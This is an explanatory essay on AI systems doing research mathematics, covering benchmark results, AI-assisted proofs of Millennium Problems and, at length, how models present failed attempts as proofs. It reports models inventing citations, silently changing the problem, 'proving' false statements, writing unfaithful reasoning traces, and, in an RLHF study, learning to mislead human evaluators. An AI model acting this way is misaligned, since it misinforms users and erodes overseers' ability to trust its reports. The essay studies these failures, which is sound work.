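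Tier 4, the top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level questions. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because by the later date Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

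First Proof tests whole proofs, using two batches of ten questions from its creators' own unpublished research. Zhao and colleagues report that human experts judged their system to have solved eight questions in each batch. Unpublished questions protect against contamination only until someone publishes the answers, so later runs on an old batch deserve less weight than the first ones.

The system, called RMA, does not consist of a single model writing a single proof. It keeps a file on each problem that contains the current proof, the known gaps, earlier attempts and notes on the literature. In each round:

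1. A critic searches the proof for gaps and records them. It also checks whether the proof has interpreted the problem in a way that makes it trivial.
2. The system ranks the gaps by how much of the proof depends on them.
3. A solver tries to repair the most serious ones, with only the relevant parts of the file in view.
4. The system revises the whole proof and evaluates it again. It does not declare the problem solved while a gap remains that would invalidate the result.

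RMA solved 42.5% of SOOHAK Challenge Hard, another set of research-level problems. Claude Opus 4.8, the model RMA was built on, solved 12.5% on its own, and GPT-5.5 solved 35%. RMA also produced valid Lean proofs for 213 of 300 statements that mathematicians had already proved, compared with 121 for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own.

Better record-keeping would not have helped a model that lacked the necessary ideas, so the gains suggest that many of the model's failures came from gaps it could fill once they were pointed out. But RMA also calls the model many more times than a single attempt does, and some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Zhao and colleagues warn that differences in budget affect their comparisons with other teams' systems.

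### Problems that nobody had solved

A benchmark of open problems avoids contamination, since there is no solution to leak. The difficulty is grading. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, get around it by choosing problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems of three main kinds:

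- The task may be to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can compute but not express in closed form. One such number comes from an integral and is about 1.77425.
- Some problems ask for a construction that beats the best published one, for example a denser packing.
- Others ask for an object with certain properties that nobody has found so far.

In the first case, a program compares the model's formula with up to 20 known digits of the number. The prompt includes at most five of these digits, so a formula chosen only to fit those would almost certainly not match the rest. A match is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not a proof. In the other two cases, a program can check the object directly.

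Most of the leading models scored under 10%, even though the set includes some problems people have solved. But GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new solutions, which either answered an open question or improved on the best published result.

Solving an open problem may not require insight. Wang and colleagues sort the unsolved problems into three levels, and they expect those in the lowest level to be solvable with known techniques. Such a problem may still be open because nobody has spent enough time on it. A model that solves it has produced new mathematics, but possibly by routine methods.

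Models have also settled famous questions. In 2026, as Wang and colleagues note, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a point and compute each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial. An example in two dimensions is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. For F it is 1 everywhere, and F's polynomial inverse takes (u, v) back to (u − v², v). According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

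A single map with such a determinant would refute this if it sent two different points to the same place, because it would then have no inverse. A computer algebra program can calculate the determinant, and anyone can substitute the two points. Mathematicians failed for decades to find such a map, but checking the one the model found doesn't require trusting the model or understanding how it found it.

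Other results need more expert scrutiny. Wang and colleagues credit an internal OpenAI model with ten results, including the existence of non-sofic groups (infinite groups that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense) and solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with a Lean proof, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, so the number of correct results may be lower than 722.

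### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the solution of each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them concerns the equations for the velocity u of an incompressible fluid with pressure p and viscosity ν:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The term f stands for an outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

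Conservation of energy does not rule out a blowup. A whirl of radius r and speed v has energy roughly proportional to v²r³. If the speed is 1/r, the energy is proportional to r, so it shrinks towards zero as the whirl becomes smaller and faster.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that stretches and spins ever faster as its core shrinks. The official version of the problem allows such a force. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version.

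OpenAI gave more details of the effort than developers usually do. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had started the model on all six remaining Millennium Problems a week earlier. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Navier–Stokes work alone cost millions of dollars and produced about 130 billion tokens. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* puts the total for all the problems attempted at about 300 billion tokens, so more than half were produced on other problems.

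The idea may not have come from the model alone. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Problems. Even a rumour helps, because it gives a team reason to think a solution is within reach.

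Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their drafts. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI denied having seen their work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports a firmer denial. According to OpenAI, an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders can't check this, so contamination is a possible concern even for an open problem if the model's developer also stores the private work of people close to solving it.

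NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier-Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and promised an unhurried evaluation. The Lean version of the proof adds confidence, although Lean checks only the code and not the written paper. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, the result is less firmly verified than the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

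On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a stronger result, a blowup without any outside force. The proof depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper, so readers cannot fully check it. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had checked the result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part above 1, it is the sum

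ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the standard estimate.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be harder to check than a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which a short program could test. Computers have confirmed that trillions of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and a single one off the line would refute the hypothesis. But a proof has to cover infinitely many zeros, so checking it means checking the whole argument.

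Alpöge released the argument as about 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, many people had run the code, and the developers and users of Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib certified the proof in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They made four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, where experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it carefully.
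2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's official kernel and several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

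The first and third checks guard against a proof of the wrong statement, and the fourth against a flaw in Lean itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof is therefore more certain to be correct than many long proofs that people have only read.

Much less is clear about the ideas behind the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. Alpöge therefore contributed at least part of the strategy, but it will be hard to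 tell which ideas were new until mathematicians can explain the argument.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but did not award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

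### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

None of these results shows how often a model succeeds. Suppose one system solves ten out of ten open problems and another solves ten out of a thousand. If their developers publish only the successes, both will have a list of ten. But a mathematician with a new problem could expect the first system to solve it, while the second would almost certainly fail.

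A correct formal proof is weak evidence that the model that wrote it is reliable. As Hindustan Times points out, a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes Lean's check. The result is trustworthy because Lean rejects the flawed arguments. An ordinary written proof from the same model doesn't go through this check, and *Beyond Benchmarks* found that most models often claim to prove false statements.

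Results that are easy to check are also likely to be over-represented. If a program can test every candidate, a system can try millions of them, discard the failures easily, and use each result to choose the next one. Wang and colleagues list several earlier discoveries of this kind, including large cap sets (sets of points in a certain finite geometry with no three in a line) and faster ways to multiply matrices. When Terence Tao and three colleagues applied Google's system AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, it rediscovered the best known constructions in most cases and improved on several.

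The Riemann proof shows that Lean can make a general theorem checkable by machine too, at least when someone has enough computing power to write the argument in code, so the bias is not simply towards constructions. In other parts of mathematical work, such as choosing good definitions or deciding which questions to ask, no program can tell a good attempt from a bad one, so successes would be harder to find by search and slower to recognise.

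The amount of computing also matters. Most people who put a problem to a chatbot get one attempt, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used up to 10,000 copies of a model that the public can't use. A system may be able to solve a problem with millions of dollars' worth of computing but not with ten dollars' worth. OpenAI disclosed that it had set the model on six Millennium Problems, and it announced a solution to only one, which gives a rough success rate of one in six. That is astonishing for problems of that difficulty, but six problems are too few for a reliable estimate, and the one it solved was the one that mathematicians expected to be solved next.

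A better estimate comes from choosing the problems and the budget in advance and reporting every failure. In a run of this kind on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, 2 of 68 open problems were solved, or about 3%. The largest public list of Erdős's problems has more than a thousand entries. If the same rate held for a thousand open problems, a developer could announce about thirty solutions, and few people would hear about the roughly 970 failures.

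## How a failed attempt comes to look like a proof

Developers can leave a model's failures unpublished, but anyone who uses the model for mathematics will see some. These failures are often hard to recognise because a model that can't prove a statement usually still writes something that looks like a proof, with lemmas, equations and a confident conclusion.

### How seldom models admit failure

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 attempted proofs by six models from mid-2025, including o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They cover 1,010 problems, most of them from national and international school competitions. Thirteen judges, each a former olympiad contestant or a finalist in a national selection, marked about 43% of the attempts correct and the rest incorrect.

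The researchers searched more than 1,700 of the incorrect solutions for cases where the model said it could not solve the problem. They found 114, less than 7%. o3 wrote 109 of these, and all the other models together wrote five. Even o3 produced a wrong proof more often than it admitted failure. The prompt told the models to write full solutions, which may have discouraged them from admitting failure, but people who want a proof give much the same instruction.

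The errors were hard to find even for experts looking for them. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake. If the judges err independently, each with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

Models had particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and about 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs, though Qwen3 was not. Having a model reread its failed attempt is therefore a poor way to keep it from presenting that attempt as a proof.

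### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A correct final answer can also hide a failed argument. Dekoninck and colleagues gave models 112 final-answer problems and had judges check the reasoning whenever the answer was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores when only the answer counted. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Although o3 admitted failure most often on proof problems, it was no more careful on problems that asked for a short answer.

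The same thing happens on easier problems. Boye and Moëll tested eight models on 50 word problems and found that 21 of the 400 attempts had a correct answer but a wrong solution. The problem with the most such attempts was whether one can put the numbers 1 to 12 on the edges of a cube so that the four edges of every face have the same sum.

Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six face sums add up to 2 × 78 = 156, and each must be 26. Seven of the models got this far. Several then concluded that a suitable numbering exists because 156 is divisible by 6. Such a numbering does exist, but divisibility doesn't prove it. If 102 replaces 12, the six sums add up to 336, which is also divisible by 6. Each face would then need a sum of 56, which is impossible for the two faces that contain 102.

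A complete proof has to include a numbering that works. One solution puts 3, 8, 6 and 9 around the top of the cube, 10, 4, 7 and 5 on the edges directly below them, and 1, 12, 2 and 11 on the upright edges, starting at the left end of the edge numbered 3. The front face then has 3 + 10 + 1 + 12 = 26, and the other five faces also sum to 26. Only o3-mini solved the problem completely, but an examiner who checked just for the answer "yes, 26" would have passed several of the other models.

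### Ways to conceal a gap

The gaps in failed proofs tend to take one of a few forms. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes four, drawn from mathematicians' comments on models' attempts at the first batch of First Proof questions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had published these comments with their own solutions in *First Proof*. A fifth, common in competition problems, is relying on a pattern that the model has checked in only a few cases.

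#### An unproved claim called standard

Suppose the task is to prove that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has a finite sum. A model could write: "It is a standard result that a sum of positive terms is finite if the terms tend to zero. The terms 1/n tend to zero, so the sum is finite." The second sentence follows from the first, but the first is false. The sum grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight.

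In one First Proof question, the mathematician Martin Hairer asks whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two agree on which events have probability zero. The two measures are not equivalent. The model started from the claim that the original measure is equivalent to a simpler one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without giving a proof or a source. That claim is false in three dimensions, which is the point the question tests, so the model reached the wrong answer even though the rest of its reasoning was correct.

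A model can make this kind of claim without using the word "standard". Boye and Moëll gave the models 15 angles that belong to five triangles and asked how many questions to an oracle are needed to assign every angle to its triangle. o1 found that there are 960 possible assignments. Each question has five possible replies, so four questions can distinguish at most 625 assignments, and at least five are needed. o1 then asserted that five are enough, given "a suitably clever choice of which angles to query". It did not describe such a choice, and the correct answer is six.

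#### An invented citation

A proof may depend on the claim that there is always a prime between two consecutive square numbers. If the model cites "Lemma 4.2" of a paper that does not exist, the step looks better supported than a bare assertion, but the model has assumed Legendre's conjecture, which number theorists have long tried to prove.

Several attempts at Andrew Blumberg's First Proof question on topology attributed nonexistent lemmas to real work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one seems to have cited an invented paper. This kind of gap is the easiest to expose because a reader can check a citation without understanding the proof.

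#### A silently changed problem

Suppose someone asks for a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The same statement for remainder 3 is much easier to prove. Take any finite list of primes with remainder 3, multiply them together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result leaves remainder 3, so at least one of its prime factors does too, and that factor can't be on the list.

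Adding 1 instead of subtracting it does not settle the original problem. For example, 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A model that gives the easy proof and ends with "this proves the claim" has written a valid proof of a different statement.

For First Proof, Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out trivial constructions, in which the distribution itself sets the rates of change. The model used a well-known general method to build a trivial one. In some runs it also replaced the polynomials named in the question with simpler related ones.

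#### A local argument treated as global

Five people sit at a round table, and each gets a red or a blue hat. Can the hats be given out so that all neighbours have different colours? A model could argue that any two neighbours can have different colours, so everyone can. The claim about each pair is true, but the conclusion is false. If the colours alternate starting with red, the fourth person has blue, and the fifth sits between the fourth and the first, who has red. Either colour for the fifth person then matches a neighbour.

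The model's answer to Mohammed Abouzaid's First Proof question had a similar gap. It showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but not that the smoothed pieces fit together where they overlap. Such a proof looks complete because every step it contains is correct.

#### A pattern checked on a few cases

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. A solver who tested the first ten values, or even the first forty, might claim that it always gives a prime. But for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is not prime because it equals 41 × 41.

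Boye and Moëll set a problem with an even later exception. The primes fill six columns, with rows running alternately from left to right and from right to left, and the task is to find when the third column first has the largest sum. All eight models claimed that this never happens and cited the first few rows as evidence, but it happens in row 83. The researchers think a short program may be the only practical way to find this out, and no model tried to write one.

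### How common each kind of gap is

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also looked for invented citations and unproved premises in eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three First Proof questions. All eight proofs failed. One of the researchers read them and found that each depended on an unjustified claim. An automatic search matched 16 of the 22 citations to existing papers, and the researchers could not confirm that any of the other six were invented.

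Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to detect the unjustified claims automatically. A program picked out sentences with phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument", and a language model judged whether the claim needed support. This worked for four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such wording, because the model had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions fail. They conclude that giving models access to the literature would help with invented citations but not with uncited false premises.

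Eight proofs by one model, with a single reader, can't show how common each kind of gap is. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models whose attempts the mathematicians discussed, and the stronger models may invent citations more often. Their attempts don't provide rates either, because the first batch was an informal experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the project did not formally grade its solutions. The categories are useful as a list of things to check in a proof.

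### Asking for a proof of something false

Finding such gaps takes an expert. Testing is easier when the statement is false, because any claimed proof must be wrong and the grader only has to check whether the model claims to have one.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built a test on this principle. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini turned each problem into a plausible but false statement, using the official solution or, where there was none, a community solution that had been checked. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the wording and discarded statements that were meaningless or too obviously false. This left 504 statements, 321 from proof problems and 183 from final-answer problems.

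One original problem is to prove that polynomials of a certain kind have a nonreal root, a solution that is not a real number, and the altered version is to prove that they have no such root. Problems with a final answer are often altered by supplying a wrong value and asking for a proof that it is right.

A language model judged each response by comparing it with the original and altered problems. A response passed if it identified the altered statement as false or restored the true one, and failed if it presented a proof of the false one. The judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 responses. The table gives failure rates for five of the ten models. Its last two columns divide the proof problems by whether the same model could prove the original statement.

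| | All statements | Proof problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 38.9% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 67.3% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models accepted the false statement more often when they couldn't solve the original problem, so part of the problem is a lack of ability. A model that can't work out what is true is less likely to detect that a statement is false. But GPT-5 also "proved" about a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it could prove. Some of these cases may be grading errors, since a small model judged the proofs of the originals. Unless such errors are very common, models often accept false statements that they could refute.

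Competition problems are a mild test, because someone who asks a model about a research conjecture may have no solution to compare its answer with. BrokenArXiv, one of the benchmarks in *Beyond Benchmarks*, uses 87 statements from papers posted between February and April 2026. A language model takes a result from a paper's abstract and makes it false, for instance by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. The model under test is then asked to prove the false statement. It passes if it identifies the statement as false or says it can't provide a proof.

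GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 16.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 14.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. Being good at writing proofs evidently doesn't prevent failure, since GPT-5.4 had earned 95% on the US olympiad of the same year. The grading is less doubtful than usual here because the model judge only checks whether the response is presented as a proof and doesn't have to assess any mathematics.

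All the statements in BrokenArXiv are false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) show in *Euston* that this can make scores misleading. They trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and rewarded it for the right verdict. On a version of BrokenArXiv that rewards disproving the statement, the model's score rose from 40% to 87%.

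The gain looked very different on a set of 200 true and 200 false statements. Before training, the model rejected 38% of each kind. After training, it rejected 79% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones. The gap between the two rates grew from zero to 27.5 percentage points, so the model had learned something. But if one statement in twenty were false, only about 7% of the statements it rejected would actually be false.

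This objection applies less to GPT-5.5, which scored 98% on olympiad proofs. A model that rejected every statement could not have done that. But measuring how often GPT-5.5 rejects true research statements would require a test that mixes true and false ones.

Newer reports still describe models presenting failed attempts as proofs. *Viva La Vida* (2026), an October study of systems in which several models search for proofs together, describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed that the answer to a problem was 3/5 and that a known bound of 2/3 could be improved. Both claims were wrong. A second copy of Gemini, acting as a verifier, found fatal flaws in the argument, and a GPT model also rejected it.

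### Problems that make no sense

Some math problems contain a mistake that a reader can notice without knowing advanced mathematics. For *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) made 1,129 flawed problems by changing questions from well-known benchmarks. The flaws include missing information, impossible situations, misused units and contradictory conditions.

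In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000. He spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves $800. In the altered version, he donates three quarters of the rest, which leaves him $500, so he can't give his daughter $700. The ideal response points this out, but a typical one reports that Zaid has −$200 left.

A model judge gave each response full, half or no credit for identifying the flaw. GPT-4o scored 61%, DeepSeek-R1 82% and Grok 3 in its reasoning mode 89%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 89% of the original problems but scored only 27% on the flawed ones. All 19 models are now old. Some of the questions are also debatable. For example, someone might reasonably take −$200 to mean that Zaid has to borrow money.

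Many of the models had the knowledge they needed. When Ma and colleagues asked whether short phrases such as "the voting result is -20 votes" made sense, general-purpose and reasoning models usually answered correctly. Adding one sentence that asked for criticism to the prompt raised the score of the general model Qwen2.5-7B from 44% to 67% and lowered its accuracy on sound problems by only about 1.4 percentage points.

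Reasoning models detected more of the flaws but often failed to work out what to do next. In Zaid's case, one model reached −$200 and then produced more than 14,000 tokens of doubts and recalculations. The negative result was good evidence that the question was faulty, but the model treated it as evidence of its own mistake.

### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

One proposed cause is right-or-wrong scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that it teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model that guesses on a hundred problems, with a 5% chance of being right on each, can expect five points, while a model that abstains gets zero. Subtracting points for wrong answers can remove this advantage.

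In training on checkable answers, an honest "I can't solve this" gets the same score as a wrong answer, so training doesn't favour the honest response, even on a problem far beyond the model's reach. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that a model learns it can get a reward only by producing an answer.

Their experiment gives this account some support. Rewarding the small model for telling true statements from false ones improved its performance by 27.5 points. Training the same model to imitate correct verdicts improved it by only about five points, a figure the researchers had to reconstruct from old logs. Petrov and colleagues also got little from imitation. They trained a small Qwen model on a selection from about 13,000 examples. Although 90% of the selected examples dealt with false statements, the model's failure rate on BrokenMath fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

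Another proposed cause is that the reward in training usually depends only on the final answer. If a model guesses the right formula from a few cases, training reinforces the guessing too. This would explain why so many of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof. It can't be the full explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less when a proof was required. The two developers may have trained their models differently, but they have not published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

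The third explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to accept what the user tells them. Earlier research that Petrov and colleagues cite found that people who rate answers, and the reward models trained on their ratings, sometimes score a persuasive answer above a truthful one. The text that models are trained on may also encourage this tendency. In textbooks and competitions, the words "prove that" almost always introduce a true statement, so it is usually safe to assume that a proof exists.

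Models can be more likely to accept a false theorem when it is presented as their own. Petrov and colleagues asked a model to propose a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false statement from BrokenMath, and then asked for a proof. Failure rates were up to 15.6 percentage points higher than when the user supplied the false statement. Deference to the user doesn't easily explain this increase, which fits better with a habit of treating whatever is already in the conversation as settled.

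Telling models to check the statement first helped, most of all with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose failure rate fell by 34.1 points. But much of the improvement came from responses in which the model proved the true statement without mentioning that the user's version was false. BrokenMath counts these responses as passes because the proved statement is true. A user who doesn't notice the substitution may still take the proof as support for the false statement.

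### What the reasoning trace leaves out

A guess that is missing from the finished proof may also be missing from the reasoning trace. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one of the two arguments must have justified an answer that the model had reached in some other way.

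The rate ranged from about 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a long trace. In solutions to Putnam competition problems, the researchers also found models that made an illogical step to reach a speculative answer and then presented it as proved, with no sign in the trace that it was a guess.

The wording of a solution is limited evidence of whether it is correct. A reasoning trace can be full of doubts and still end in a correct proof, or contain none and rest on a guess, so someone has to check a step to find out whether it is valid.

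### A rapid change between two versions

None of these causes makes the behaviour permanent. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the pass rate on BrokenArXiv rose by 34 percentage points, or about 30 of the 87 statements, which is far more than chance would explain.

The two models were much closer in mathematical ability. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 gained three points on the US olympiad and seven on research questions with short answers, and proved no more theorems in Lean than its predecessor. A general improvement in mathematics is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change. It seems that a developer can make a model far less likely to present false proofs without first making it much better at finding correct ones, though GPT-5.5 still claimed to have proved more than a quarter of the false statements. How OpenAI achieved the reduction can't be determined from the scores.

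## Why readers without expertise accept wrong solutions

People often ask a model for help with mathematics because they can't solve the problem themselves, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard for them to judge the answer. Even former olympiad contestants miss some errors in competition proofs, and most people who ask a model for help have far less training.

### What a reader can judge

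Readers who can't follow an argument can still notice whether it is fluent, looks professional, sounds confident and reaches the conclusion they expected. A solution can have all these qualities and still be wrong because it relies on a false assumption, includes a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, misses a case, or proves a different statement from the one the reader asked about.

Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The working is short and tidy, and the answer is correct. But a solver can cross out only a number that divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and here the 6 is just a digit. The same method turns 12/24, which equals 1/2, into 1/4. Readers who already know that 16/64 is 1/4 may be more likely to accept the method because it gave the answer they expected.

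Poor writing used to be a sign that a proof might be wrong. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. Readers could therefore set many bad proofs aside without finding the error. Tao says that "AI has broken that signal", because a model's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

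Polish has never been a perfect sign that a proof is correct. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the audience applauded, but a reviewer later found a serious flaw that took about a year to repair. Still, Wiles was an excellent mathematician who had worked on the proof for seven years, whereas a model can produce a polished but invalid argument in minutes.

### How much a reader's approval is worth

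An example with invented rates shows what happens when wrong solutions look almost as good as right ones. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and a reader accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The reader then accepts 57 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, so only 67% of the accepted solutions are right, compared with 60% if the reader had accepted every solution unread.

In general, if a share a of the solutions is right, and the reader accepts a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted solution is right is

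at / (at + (1 − a)f).

The table gives this chance for other invented rates. The reader always accepts 95% of the right solutions.

| Solutions that are right | Reader accepts 70% of wrong ones | Reader accepts 30% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 60% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |

On easy problems, the reader does well mainly because the model's solutions are usually correct. On problems the model usually gets wrong, most of the solutions that even the more careful reader accepts are wrong too. The reader's rejections are more informative than acceptances. In the first example, 12 of the 15 solutions the reader rejects are wrong.

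### Experiments with human readers

Most of the evidence on how often people accept wrong answers comes from subjects other than mathematics. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reading comprehension and programming. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to give highly rated answers.

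In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong answers.

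| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False acceptance rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming after training, while the models became hardly any more accurate. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

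The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In programming, Wen and colleagues based the reward on passing the two simplest tests rather than on human ratings, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs in roughly this way.

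When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from rewarding answers that look right to a hurried reader. Both models were small and are now old, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the effect is in current models.

In a newer study, *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), readers detected wrong solutions much better. Its participants, 38 engineering students, saw four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, each a multiple-choice answer with a brief explanation. Two of the four were wrong. The students accepted wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected correct ones 21.1% of the time. If 60% of solutions were right and readers made errors at these rates, 94% of the solutions they accepted would be right.

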